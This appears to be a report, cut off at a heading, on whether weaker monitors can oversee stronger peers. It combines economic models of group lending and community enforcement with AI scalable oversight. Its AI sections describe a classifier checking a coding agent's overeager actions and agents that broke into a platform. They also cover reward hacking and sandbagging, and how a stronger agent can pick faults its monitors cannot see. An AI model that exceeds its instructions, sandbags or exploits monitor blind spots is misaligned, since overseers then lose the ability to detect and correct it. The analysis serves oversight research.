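# Mutual monitoring among peers of unequal expertise: can weaker monitors oversee stronger ones?

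## Mutual monitoring, unequal expertise and the conditions for deterrence

In mutual monitoring, the agents who do a piece of work also check, report on or sanction one another. Economists contrast this with supervision by a principal, an outside party such as an employer or lender for whom the agents work and who sets their rewards and penalties. The main attraction of mutual monitoring is that people who live or work side by side often know things about each other that a principal could find out only at great expense. A good scheme gives them a reason to act on what they know.

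Group lending is the standard example. The Grameen Bank of Bangladesh makes small loans to villagers who form groups of about five. *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) describes how the members guarantee one another's loans. Two members borrow first, the next two can apply if those repayments go well, and the fifth comes last. If anyone falls behind, the whole group risks losing access to credit. In the late 1980s the bank was making about 475,000 loans a month, averaging $70, and recovering 98% of them, while conventional lenders in the country recovered 30 to 40%. Monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since members also chose their partners and helped each other through bad months.

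Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, modelled peer monitoring with two neighbours who cosign each other's loans. Cosigning gets the borrower a lower interest rate, but the cosigner owes the bank a sum if the borrower defaults. Each neighbour therefore has a reason to care whether the other is putting the money into a risky project. Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible when careful work and honest reporting are each agent's best choice, given what the others do.

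Both models assume that neighbours can tell good conduct from bad. Varian assumes that borrowers recognise a good credit risk more easily than the loan officer does, and Stiglitz assumes that neighbours learn about each other with essentially no effort because they live nearby. This is reasonable for village lending, because a farmer can see that a neighbour's field is still unplanted without being the better farmer. It is much less reasonable when the work is hard to judge and the person checking it is less skilled than the person who did it.

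### Scalable oversight

AI developers face that harder case, which they call scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recount in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision in training. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, define it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and model it as a game between a guard and a usually more capable opponent trying to get past it.

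Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a working example. Since March 2026, it has had a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that reviewer was a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model. When the agent runs on one of Anthropic's larger Opus models, a weaker model is checking a stronger one. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

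The agent does not review the classifier here, so the monitoring is not mutual. Code review among agents is closer to mutual monitoring, and it is already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.) However, Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using in production the more elaborate protocols designed for scalable oversight, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code.

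The question is whether peers can keep one another in line when the weaker cannot see misconduct by stronger peers who know better, or mistakes that the stronger overlook and would have been glad to fix. These two problems need separate answers.

### Three ways a check can fail

A careful, honest reviewer can still miss a fault. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its classifier were of this kind. The classifier detected that an action was dangerous, such as deleting something or overwriting the history of shared code, but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

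A skipped check is different, because the reviewer could have seen the fault and didn't look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom approved or refused a coding agent's requests one at a time. Partway through, the experimenters swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, and since nobody's knowledge of dangerous commands shrinks that much in one sitting, the decline looks like a loss of attention. The low starting level is harder to interpret. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, and some of them may simply not have recognised the command. (The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.)

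Some faults are deliberately concealed. Stiglitz allows for this among borrowers: two neighbours who cosign each other's loans may decide together to take the risky project and agree not to report it. Such collusion requires an accomplice, but an agent with enough of an advantage over its reviewer can conceal a fault alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which a human adviser argued for an answer before a less informed judge, and many of the judge's errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. To guard against something similar, Anthropic's designers strip out the coding agent's own explanations before the classifier reads the record, so that the agent cannot use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision.

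Incentives can reduce skipped checks and concealment. A cosigner who will have to pay for a default has a reason to monitor the borrower, and a worker who expects to be caught has less reason to hide anything. Incentives don't directly help a reviewer who is already trying but can't see the fault. A large enough reward might lead that reviewer to study the subject or bring in a specialist, but it would then work by adding the missing expertise.

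The three can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) discusses an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and METR delegated much of the reading to other AI agents. It warned that these analysts might have made errors it hadn't caught, and that its methods were not robust to deliberate deception by them. A principal in that position sees only that a report omits something, so punishing every omission would mean punishing some reviewers for missing what they were unable to see.

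### Nested and overlapping expertise

How much a weaker reviewer can contribute depends on both how many types of fault it recognises and which ones. Suppose a piece of work can contain ten types of fault, and the strong agent recognises types 1 to 8.

Expertise is nested when the stronger agent sees every fault the weaker one sees, and more. Suppose the strong agent recognises fault types 1 to 8. If the weak agent recognises types 1 to 5, the pair covers no more than the strong agent does alone. Expertise overlaps when each agent sees some faults the other misses. If the weak agent instead recognises types 1 to 4 and type 9, the pair covers nine types, even though the weak agent still recognises only five.

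Joint coverage is the right measure for honest mistakes because both agents want to find them. It is misleading when the strong agent misbehaves, because the strong agent won't report what it sees and only the weak agent's coverage counts. With nested expertise, the weak agent adds nothing to joint coverage but is still useful because it can catch types 1 to 5. The strong agent can commit types 6 to 8 unobserved. With overlapping expertise, the weak agent can catch only types 1 to 4 among the faults that the strong agent could commit knowingly, which leaves types 5 to 8 open. In this example, the overlapping reviewer finds more of the faults that the strong agent overlooks than the nested reviewer does, but slightly fewer of those it hides.

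Overlap also makes it harder for the strong agent to monitor the weak one. When expertise is nested, the strong agent can recognise anything the weak one might knowingly do wrong. When it overlaps, the weak agent could commit type 9 without being caught. Neither agent can recognise type 10 in either case.

AI models seem to show both patterns, depending on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared how well models verify one another's answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, models of the same size from different families checked each other as well as a substantially stronger model did, and the gap in ability had almost no correlation with success (0.12). On TriviaQA, where models must supply facts without a list of options, stronger verifiers did better, with a correlation of 0.63. The MMLU result fits overlapping expertise,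 and the TriviaQA result is closer to nesting. However, both results are about catching mistakes, and a model that does this well may still do badly against a peer that is hiding something.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent can gain g by misbehaving. A monitor flags a fault that is there with probability q, the detection probability, and flags sound work with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Each flag costs the agent a penalty F. Misbehaving then yields g − qF on average. Behaving yields −fF, since honest workers sometimes pay too. Honesty is at least as good a choice when

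(q − f)F ≥ g.

This is a standard result in the economics of law enforcement. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) first assume that a person breaks the law whenever the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. They then allow for mistakes. If the authorities examine a person with probability p, acquit the guilty with probability a and convict the innocent with probability c, the person breaks the law when the gain exceeds (1 − a − c)p times the fine. Substituting q = p(1 − a) and f = pc gives the condition above.

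False alarms weaken deterrence because an agent who is likely to be penalized anyway has less to gain from behaving. Standard theory treats convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally damaging to deterrence (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012). A reviewer who flags 5% of all work at random flags faulty and sound work at the same rate (q = f = 0.05), so no penalty of any size would deter anyone.

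With a gain of 1 and no false alarms, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

| Who is watching | Detection probability | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor who catches half of faults | 0.5 | 2 |
| One monitor who catches one in twenty | 0.05 | 20 |
| Five independent monitors at 0.05 each | 0.226 | about 4.4 |
| Five monitors at 0.05 with the same blind spots | 0.05 | 20 |
| Monitors who cannot see the fault | 0 | no penalty suffices |

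The figure for five independent monitors comes from the chance that all of them miss, which is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. Their false alarms accumulate too. If each also flags 1% of sound work and any single flag triggers the penalty, the group needs a penalty of about 5.6, compared with 25 for one such monitor. Adding monitors therefore helps a great deal when their misses are independent, but not at all when they all miss the same things. More reviewers can average out noise but not a shared error, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that supervision from weaker models can be noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong.

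Raising the penalty also has limits. Polinsky and Shavell note that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, and they cite an estimate that the probability of arrest for drunk driving is about 0.003. At that probability, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain to deter the offender. Grameen's borrowers own little, so the bank's real threat is the loss of future credit. An AI agent owns nothing, and the nearest equivalent of a fine is a lower reward in training.

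Current AI monitors look good on measured detection rates. Anthropic's classifier has a detection rate (q) of about 0.83 and a false-alarm rate (f) of about 0.004, so a penalty of roughly 1.2 times the gain would be enough to deter an agent that responds to penalties. Hall and Thompson found that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best AI auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a test) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's true abilities). The sandbagging figure implies a penalty of about 1.3 times the gain.

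The condition does not include the harm that false alarms do to everyone else. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, misses only 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. Its q − f is slightly larger than the full system's, but it would interrupt about twenty times as much legitimate work.

A more serious difficulty is that these tests contain only faults that somebody already knew about. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. In the data that Hall and Thompson used, human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour, and researchers had typically instructed a model to sandbag. The sample therefore omits faults that nobody recognised, which are the worrying ones when weaker reviewers oversee a stronger agent. An average can also conceal how detection varies. A q of 0.05 could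 mean that reviewers have a one-in-twenty chance of catching any fault, or that they always catch one type in twenty and never catch the rest. An agent that knows which types the reviewers miss will choose its faults from those, for which q is zero.

### Four views

Varian, Michihiro Kandori and other economists have shown how peers can police one another, provided that they can recognise misconduct. Sceptics reply that no reward, however large, will get peers to report a fault that none of them can see. Peer prediction rewards each agent according to how its report relates to other agents' reports, and researchers who work on it think that a principal can use it to score strong agents against each other without knowing the correct answer. Advocates of debate want strong agents to expose each other's faults to a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes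 their hope that this adversarial exchange will bring out information the judge could not have found alone.

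## The case that peers can police one another: Varian's lending groups and Kandori's communities

The economists' case for mutual monitoring starts from the fact that those who need information often don't have it. Varian notes that a village moneylender in Bangladesh could charge 150% interest a year when world rates were between 10 and 20%. Outside banks couldn't undercut the moneylender, who already knew the clients, because the loans were too small to cover the cost of checking each borrower. But the borrowers' neighbours knew them too, so a bank could lend without knowing its borrowers as long as those neighbours stood to lose from a default.

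*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes field evidence that local pressure matters, from Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty's research on primary schools in western Kenya. School committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who had fallen behind with fees, and the schools there had less money and worse facilities. Miguel and Gugerty attribute this to people being able to sanction members of their own group but not outsiders. Unpaid fees suit peer enforcement because anyone on the committee can see who hasn't paid.

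In both Varian's and Stiglitz's models, the bank is a principal that writes the contract, decides what happens after a default, and delegates only the monitoring. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) has no principal. Members of a community deal with changing partners and punish cheating themselves because it is in their interest. If monitoring fails in Varian's setting, the bank still sees the unpaid loans and can change the contract, but nobody has that role in Kandori's.

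### Keeping bad risks out of a lending group

Varian and Stiglitz both take Grameen's recovery rate from the same 1988 article in a Ford Foundation newsletter, so their agreement on it is not independent confirmation. Varian's contribution is a model of why the scheme might work. (It assumes a lender out for profit, which Grameen was not.)

In this model, a good borrower turns a loan of 1 into V, which is more than 1, and a bad borrower produces nothing. The loan officer can pay K to interview an applicant and learn which type they are. If K is greater than V − 1, the interview costs more than a single loan can earn. If bad borrowers are also common enough that lending without interviews loses money, nobody gets a loan.

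The bank can avoid this problem by lending to groups. It invites people to apply in groups of n, interviews one member chosen at random, and lends either to the whole group or to nobody. If everyone in the group is good, the bank makes money when n(V − 1) exceeds K. With V = 1.5 and K = 2, the bank loses 1.5 on a loan to one interviewed borrower, but earns 2.5 on a group of five, or 0.5 after subtracting the cost of the interview.

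Everything then depends on whether good borrowers will keep bad ones out. Varian supposes that a bad borrower asks to join n good ones and offers them the entire loan as a bribe, which comes to 1/n each. If they accept, the bank interviews the bad borrower with probability 1/(n + 1), and then nobody gets anything. Otherwise each good member receives V − 1 plus the bribe. If they refuse, each receives V − 1 for certain. Refusing is better when

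n/(n + 1) × (V − 1 + 1/n) < V − 1,

which simplifies to V > 2. The size of the group drops out, because in a larger group the bank is less likely to pick the bad member but each good member's share of the bribe is smaller.

This is a demanding condition, since few small businesses double their money. Grameen, however, lends to its members in turn, and a default by one blocks the loans of those behind. Varian adds this by assuming that the bad borrower has an even chance of coming before any given good member, who would then keep the bribe and lose the loan. Refusing is now better when

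n/(n + 1) × [1/n + (V − 1)/2] < V − 1,

or V > 1 + 2/(n + 2). For a group with four good members the threshold is about 1.33. At V = 1.5, for example, refusing the bribe is worth 0.5 to each of them. Accepting it is worth 0.6 when the bank lends to everybody at once but only 0.4 when it lends in turn. As the group grows, the threshold falls towards 1, so that almost any worthwhile project is enough.

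This result is impressive for such a small change in the rules, but the good members in the model know exactly who the bad risk is without having to make any effort to find out.

If members can't tell good borrowers from bad, bad borrowers join without having to bribe anyone, and the groups are no better than the population they come from. The bank then learns about only one person from an interview. If that person is good, the bank earns V − 1 on the loan, which doesn't cover the cost of the interview, and it loses money on average on all the others. If the person is bad, the bank has wasted K. Making the members' losses larger wouldn't help, since they still wouldn't know whom to turn away.

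In *Optimal Collective Contract Without Peer Information or Peer Monitoring*, Daripa (2008) observes that models of group lending usually assume peers are fully informed. Daripa finds this assumption plausible for a Grameen group in a village but not for larger credit cooperatives, such as the urban ones in Germany, which averaged 469 members in 1908. Daripa proposes a contract that requires each borrower to know only their own project. Everyone receives a small initial loan. Those who want to invest borrow the rest and pay an additional fee if they succeed. Those who don't invest lend their initial loan back and earn a return funded by the fees. With the right fee, people with poor projects prefer not to invest.

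Daripa's scheme shows that a principal can sometimes do without informed peers. It gets borrowers to act on what they know about themselves, so it would not help with weaknesses they are unaware of.

### Making cosigners watch each other

Even after a group has chosen good members, a borrower can misuse the money, and Stiglitz's model addresses this problem. Each borrower can put the loan into a safe project or a risky one, which pays more if it succeeds but succeeds less often. A borrower whose project fails repays nothing. The bank therefore bears much of the cost of failure, and a borrower may prefer the risky project even when it is worth less overall. The temptation grows with the size of the loan, so the bank limits how much it lends.

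An invented example shows how cosigning changes this. Suppose a $100 loan can fund either a safe project that returns $150 with probability 0.9 or a risky one that returns $190 with probability 0.5. The average returns are $135 and $95. A bank that expects the safe project and needs to recover $100 on average will ask for a repayment of about $111. The borrower would then make an average of $35.0 from the safe project and $39.4 from the risky one, and so would choose the risky one. The bank foresees this and refuses to lend the $100.

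Now suppose two neighbours cosign each other's loans. If only one defaults, the other pays the bank $40. These payments let the bank cut the repayment to about $107. Each neighbour still makes $35.0 on average if both choose the safe project, but only $31.4 if both choose the risky one, because they would then often have to pay for each other's failures. So they choose the safe project, and the bank can make the loan.

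Cosigning shifts risk from a bank to people less able to bear it, but Stiglitz proves that the borrowers still gain overall when the cosigner's liability is small. The lower interest rate compensates them for the additional risk, and the larger loan leaves them better off.

The comparison above is between both neighbours choosing the safe project and both choosing the risky one. Stiglitz compares the same two cases, on the grounds that the neighbours decide together and neither can deceive the other. If one could secretly switch to the risky project, that neighbour would make $39.4, and the honest one's average would fall from $35.0 to $20.6. So when one cosigner can't judge the other's project, joint liability stops working and also makes the less knowledgeable neighbour pay for the other's gamble.

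Stiglitz concludes that groups should be small and should choose their own members. In a large group, each member would rather leave the effort of monitoring, and the ill will it causes, to somebody else. If borrowers choose their own groups, the safest will choose one another, followed by the next safest, until only the riskiest are left to group together, so members of each group will carry similar risks. If people sorted themselves by skill in the same way, the competence gap within each group would also shrink, but the least able would have only one another to check their work.

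### Teaching the weaker agent

Varian also concludes that a principal should prefer a monitor who makes the right action cheaper for the agent to one who makes the wrong action more expensive. A one-dollar change in either cost makes the right action more attractive, relative to the wrong one, by the same amount. But lowering the cost of the right action also makes the job more worth having, so the principal doesn't have to pay as much to fill it. This argument leads to a model in which stronger agents teach weaker ones.

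The model has strong and weak agents, and the principal can't tell them apart. Strong agents produce any given output at a lower cost. Suppose that output x costs a strong agent x²/2 and a weak agent x², and that each unit is worth 1 to the principal. Ideally, the principal would have strong agents produce 1 and weak agents 0.5, and pay each just enough to cover the cost. But the weak agent's contract would then pay 0.25 for work that costs a strong agent only 0.125, so a strong agent could pose as a weak one and keep the difference.

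To prevent this, the principal has to pay strong agents a premium at least as large as what they could make by posing as weak. It can reduce that premium by setting a lower target for weak agents. In this example the best target is one third, which wastes some of the weak agents' potential but lowers the premium to about 0.056.

Varian then pairs the agents. In each pair, one agent works in the first period and the other can advise. The adviser works in the second period, on terms that depend on how much the first agent produced. Teaching takes no effort and works perfectly, so a weak agent with a strong adviser becomes strong. If half the agents are strong, the chance of high output in the first period rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because only a pair of weak agents now fails to produce it.

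A strong adviser will teach only if it pays. Write s for a payment, x for the output required in return, and c for a strong agent's cost. Varian's condition is

s(after success) − c(x after success) ≥ s(after failure) − c(x after failure).

The left side is what the adviser earns in the second period as an acknowledged strong agent, after the first agent produces high output. The right side is what the adviser could earn by staying silent, letting the first agent fail, and then taking the contract meant for a weak agent.

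After a failure, the principal can infer that the remaining agent is weak, because a strong adviser would have taught. It no longer has to worry about strong agents posing as weak ones, so it would like to raise the target from one third to the efficient 0.5. But if strong advisers expected that, they would stay silent, which would earn them 0.125 instead of the 0.056 they get from teaching. The principal therefore has to promise to keep the target at one third and then stick to it, even though it knows by then that the low target is wasteful. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

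Teaching narrows the competence gap, whereas monitoring takes it as given and uses what the weaker agent already knows. I therefore think teaching is the more promising of Varian's ideas when expertise is unequal, although his model makes it too easy. A single effortless lesson removes the whole difference between the two agents. At the optimum, a strong adviser earns exactly as much by staying silent as by teaching, so if teaching took any effort, the adviser would need higher pay to do it. Varian also claims only that teaching makes the weaker agent a better producer, not a better monitor, though in many jobs the same knowledge would serve for both.

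Weak agents would pay a strong agent to teach them even if the principal did nothing to arrange it, because they earn nothing above their costs while strong agents earn a premium. Each weak agent would gain by being the only one to learn. But if all of them learned, the principal would know that every agent was strong and could stop paying the premium, which would leave the agents worse off as a group.

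Wernerfelt (1990), in a comment on Varian's article, argues that the teaching result depends on linking one agent's pay to another's output, and that the sequence of periods is not essential. Firms link pay in this way when they reward trainers partly for how well their trainees perform, or hold supervisors partly responsible for the staff they select.

Wernerfelt also doubts that peer groups are the best answer in large markets. They are bound to look good in models like Varian's, because a principal with several agents can always ignore the links between them and do no worse than if there were none. Peer groups should instead be compared with specialists, such as credit bureaus that identify good borrowers and schools that sell knowledge. Specialists are inefficient on a small scale, but Wernerfelt conjectures that they overtake peer groups as the market grows. Wernerfelt offers only anecdotal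 support, noting that Western banks of the time did not use Grameen's methods. Monitoring by specialists is not mutual monitoring among peers, but if the conjecture is right, it matters a good deal for unequal expertise, because a specialist can justify learning to recognise things that no individual peer would find worth studying.

### Punishment by contagion

Kandori's communities have no bank or credit bureau, and their dealings are usually modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two partners who cooperate earn 1 each. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. In a single meeting, each partner earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. Partners who meet repeatedly can deter each other by threatening to stop cooperating, but that threat is weak if they are unlikely to meet again.

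In the hardest case that Kandori considers, members meet at random and know nothing beyond their own experience, so they can't single out a cheat for punishment. Everyone cooperates until somebody cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. The number of people cheating roughly doubles each round at first. In a community of 1,000, a single act of cheating spreads to about two thirds of the members after ten rounds and to nearly all of them after twelve. People stay honest because cheating would set off this collapse and leave them with almost no honest partners to exploit.

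The spread is so fast that it takes only about ten more rounds in a community of a million than in one of 1,000, so size matters less than one might expect. With the payoffs above, members do better by being honest if they value the next round at least about 93% as much as the current one in the smaller community, and about 97% as much in the larger. Wolitzky gives the general result that sufficiently patient members can sustain cooperation in a community of any given size, but for any given level of patience there is a size at which cooperation fails. The patience required rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the size.

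The threat also has to be credible. Someone who has just met a cheat might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. Kandori showed that, for some payoffs, victims will carry out the punishment. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, extended this result by softening the punishment, for example by letting a public random signal restart cooperation from time to time.

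Mistakes are a bigger problem. Kandori conceded, in a passage that Sugaya and Wolitzky quote, that contagion punishes innocent people and that a little noise is enough to destroy cooperation throughout the community. Ellison's softer version can survive rare mistakes, but Wolitzky points out that this result is for a community of fixed size as mistakes become ever rarer. It fails if the community grows while the expected number of mistakes per round stays the same. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) found that a tolerant form of contagion is the best a community can do if partners never settle for one outcome when another would be better for both. Even then, welfare falls as monitoring gets noisier.

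People who cheat whatever the consequences do still more damage. Wolitzky's survey presents a theorem, from work with Takuo Sugaya, that assumes each member has a small, fixed chance of being such a person. In a large anonymous community, average payoffs then fall almost to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the other members are. Letting members recognise their partners helps only if the same pairs meet often. Otherwise members take too long to learn about everybody, because each meeting reveals one fact about one person. Gossip can solve this, because partners can share what they know about the whole community each time they meet.

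Even without such people, real groups may not adopt contagion. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had groups of 6 or 14 people play a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round each time. They chose the payoffs so that Kandori's equilibrium existed. Cooperation became the norm with experience when players kept the same partner, but cheating quickly became the norm when partners changed at random. Neither smaller groups nor information about a partner's past did much to prevent this. Every player could see when a partner had cheated, so a competence gap can't explain the result. It seems more likely that contagion is a possible equilibrium, but people have no particular reason to expect one another to follow it.

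All of these models assume that members can see cheating. Wolitzky explicitly assumes that each player observes the current partner's action perfectly and learns nothing about other meetings. Contagion depends heavily on this assumption because cheating spreads only when victims notice it. If victims noticed only one time in twenty, the number of people cheating would grow by about 5% a round at first instead of doubling. Cheating would take about 140 rounds to reach half of a community of 1,000, and members would have to value the next round at about 99.5% of the current one for honesty to be in their interest. False alarms would make matters worse, since any one of them could set off the same collapse even if nobody had cheated.

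### Labels and reputations

Kandori's other main result gives members more information about one another. Each carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a fixed rule updates it after every meeting. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, explains that Kandori needs only two labels, roughly "nice" and "guilty". Members cooperate with nice partners and punish guilty ones. A guilty member who accepts the punishment has some chance in each round of becoming nice again. Members who refuse to punish a guilty partner become guilty themselves, so members have a reason to punish even though the original offence did them no harm.

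Kandori proves that, with such labels, sufficiently patient members can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Game theorists call this type of result a folk theorem. It is much stronger than the contagion result. The community can direct punishment at the guilty, and a single offence doesn't have to end cooperation throughout the community.

Wolitzky shows that a label recording only a member's own actions may not be enough, because it doesn't distinguish cheating an honest partner from punishing a guilty one. In a prisoner's dilemma where cheating is more tempting against a cooperator than against another cheat, such labels leave universal cheating as the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which everyone would lose by deviating. Recording the partner's actions as well restores cooperation, even in an infinitely large population. So does letting members walk away, because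 they have no selfish reason to refuse to deal with an honest partner, so a refusal is unlikely to be cheating in disguise.

Whoever updates the labels therefore has to know what a member did and often whether it was justified, which may be the harder judgement in skilled work. A surgeon who departs from the usual procedure might be careless, or might be responding to something a less experienced colleague hasn't noticed.

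In Kandori's model, members' labels are updated according to what they actually did, but real labels depend on somebody's report. Wolitzky describes how eBay used to let buyers and sellers rate each other, and sellers retaliated against buyers who left bad ratings. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings. That was a sensible change for buyers who know they have received poor goods and are afraid to say so, but it doesn't help buyers who can't tell that the goods are poor, because they will honestly leave a good rating.

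### A community with two tiers

The folk theorem also doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. Dal Bó gives an example with a "king" and three "serfs" who meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 2 each, a cheat earns 4 against a cooperator, who loses 3, and two cheats earn nothing. The king always cheats, and the serfs always cooperate. The king earns 4 a round and the serfs average one third. The serfs accept this because any deviation would end all cooperation and leave them with nothing. The king can exploit them only so far, because they know exactly what he is doing and would stop cooperating if their average fell below zero.

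The following illustration is original to this report, with payoffs taken from Dal Bó's example. Suppose that half the members of a large community are strong and half are weak. Strong members recognise any cheating. Weak members recognise cheating by one another but mistake cheating by strong members for cooperation. They may be buying advice or repairs whose quality they can't judge, and the losses may appear much later or seem like bad luck. Everyone follows Kandori's contagion rule and cooperates until they notice that somebody has cheated them.

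Strong members then have reason to be honest with one another, because a strong victim would notice and start the contagion. Weak members have the same reason to be honest with everybody. But a strong member who cheats a weak one gains 2 and goes unpunished, because the victim doesn't notice and keeps cooperating. In the deterrence condition, the detection probability is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter the cheating.

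If everyone were honest, each member would earn 2 a round. Instead, strong members average 3 by cooperating with their equals and cheating the weak. Weak members earn 2 from one another and lose 3 to the strong, for an average of −0.5, which is worse than the zero they would get if all cooperation collapsed. Dal Bó's serfs would have stopped cooperating at that point, but the weak members here don't know they have reached it.

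Labels that depended on victims' complaints would not change this, since the strong members would all have clean records. Another strong member could recognise the cheating, but is not present at the meeting and profits from the same practice. Weak members might eventually notice that they are doing badly and suspect the strong as a group. They could then stop their losses by refusing to deal with any strong member, but this would punish honest and dishonest strong members equally, and so give neither a reason to be honest.

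## The case that no incentive reaches a fault nobody can see

Sceptics of mutual monitoring can accept everything Varian and Kandori proved and still object that rewards and punishments depend on reports, and people can report only what they notice. A strong agent whose misconduct looks like good work to everyone else will get the same reports, and so the same rewards, whether it behaves or not. On this view, peers can deter only the misconduct they can detect, and preventing the rest requires a check from outside the group.

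### What counts as detectable

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, makes this precise. A principal employs several agents who act in private, observe something about one another and report it. The principal pays them according to the reports. Misconduct is undetectable if it leaves the probability of every possible set of reports unchanged, provided that everyone else works and reports honestly. Let P(s) be the probability of reports s when an agent behaves, P′(s) the probability when it misbehaves, and w(s) its pay. If misbehaving brings a direct gain g, the total benefit is

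g + Σ [P′(s) − P(s)] × w(s),

summed over all possible reports. If P′ and P are the same, the sum is zero however the principal sets the pay, and the agent keeps g.

Rahman also proves the converse. A principal who can make large enough payments can enforce any pattern of behaviour from which no agent has a profitable, undetectable deviation. If payments can't exceed z in either direction, the gain from a deviation can be at most z times the total change it causes in the report probabilities. For a monitor who either flags the work or doesn't, that total is 2(q − f). The gap F between the highest and lowest payment is 2z, so the requirement becomes (q − f)F ≥ g, which is the deterrence condition again.

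Detectability in this sense is a generous standard, because nobody has to catch the offender in the act. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, consider companies that secretly undercut their rivals' prices. A company can't see a rival's discounts, but its own sales suffer more often when the rival is offering them. One bad month proves nothing, yet the change in frequency is enough to base incentives on. In the same way, a client who can't judge an engineer's drawings can still notice that the engineer's bridges crack. Misconduct is undetectable only if nothing that anyone observes becomes even slightly more or less likely. (The evidence also has to arrive while there is still some pay to withhold.)

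Some misconduct looks exactly like work to the monitor, so incentives cannot deter it. In Rahman's main example, a monitor called Robinson can tell whether a worker called Friday is working or idle. In one variation, Friday can also play solitaire, which Robinson cannot distinguish from work. Paying for signs of work can stop Friday from idling but not from playing solitaire, however closely Robinson watches. A weak reviewer has the same problem when they cannot tell plausible but worthless work from good work.

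### Giving the monitor a reason to look

A monitor who could see a fault may still not bother to check. Suppose a check costs 1, a confirmed find earns 100, and a check of faulty work finds the fault with probability q. If a share r of the work is faulty, each check earns 100qr on average. Checking covers its cost only if r is at least 1/(100q), which is 2% when q is 0.5 and 20% when q is 0.05.

Good behaviour thus makes checking less rewarding, and weak monitors lose their reason to check sooner than better ones. At a fault rate of 5%, the better monitor earns an average of 2.5 from a check that costs 1, while the weaker one earns 0.25 and so has no reason to check. Once monitors stop checking, workers have less reason to be careful, and faults become more common until checking is worthwhile again. A group with weak monitors could settle at a fault rate ten times that of a group with better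 ones, even if its members were no more dishonest.

Patient players can sustain cooperation even when monitoring is burdensome. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) study repeated games in which players can see what others did only by giving up some payoff, and prove a folk theorem that holds however large that sacrifice is. However, a player who makes the sacrifice sees accurately, so the result doesn't show that patience helps when players can't see a fault even after checking.

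Rahman's solution is to plant faults. Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

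The contract for Robinson works the same way. Suppose the principal secretly tells Friday to shirk 10% of the time. Robinson gets 10 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked, about 1.11 for correctly reporting that Friday worked, and nothing for a wrong answer. If he monitors, he is always right and earns 2 on average. If he rests, he saves effort worth 1 and earns 1 on average by always giving the same answer, whichever it is. The two options are equally good for him, so slightly higher payments make monitoring the better one.

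Many organisations already do something like this. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' X-ray screens, and that police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near their own officers. Researchers have also sent journals manuscripts containing deliberate errors.

Rahman's contract also avoids an endless chain of monitors watching monitors. Suppose Robinson finds a shortcut that produces the same reports as careful monitoring, whatever Friday does. No planted fault can expose the shortcut, but the principal has no reason to object to it, because it catches everything that careful monitoring would catch.

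### When the monitor can't see the planted fault

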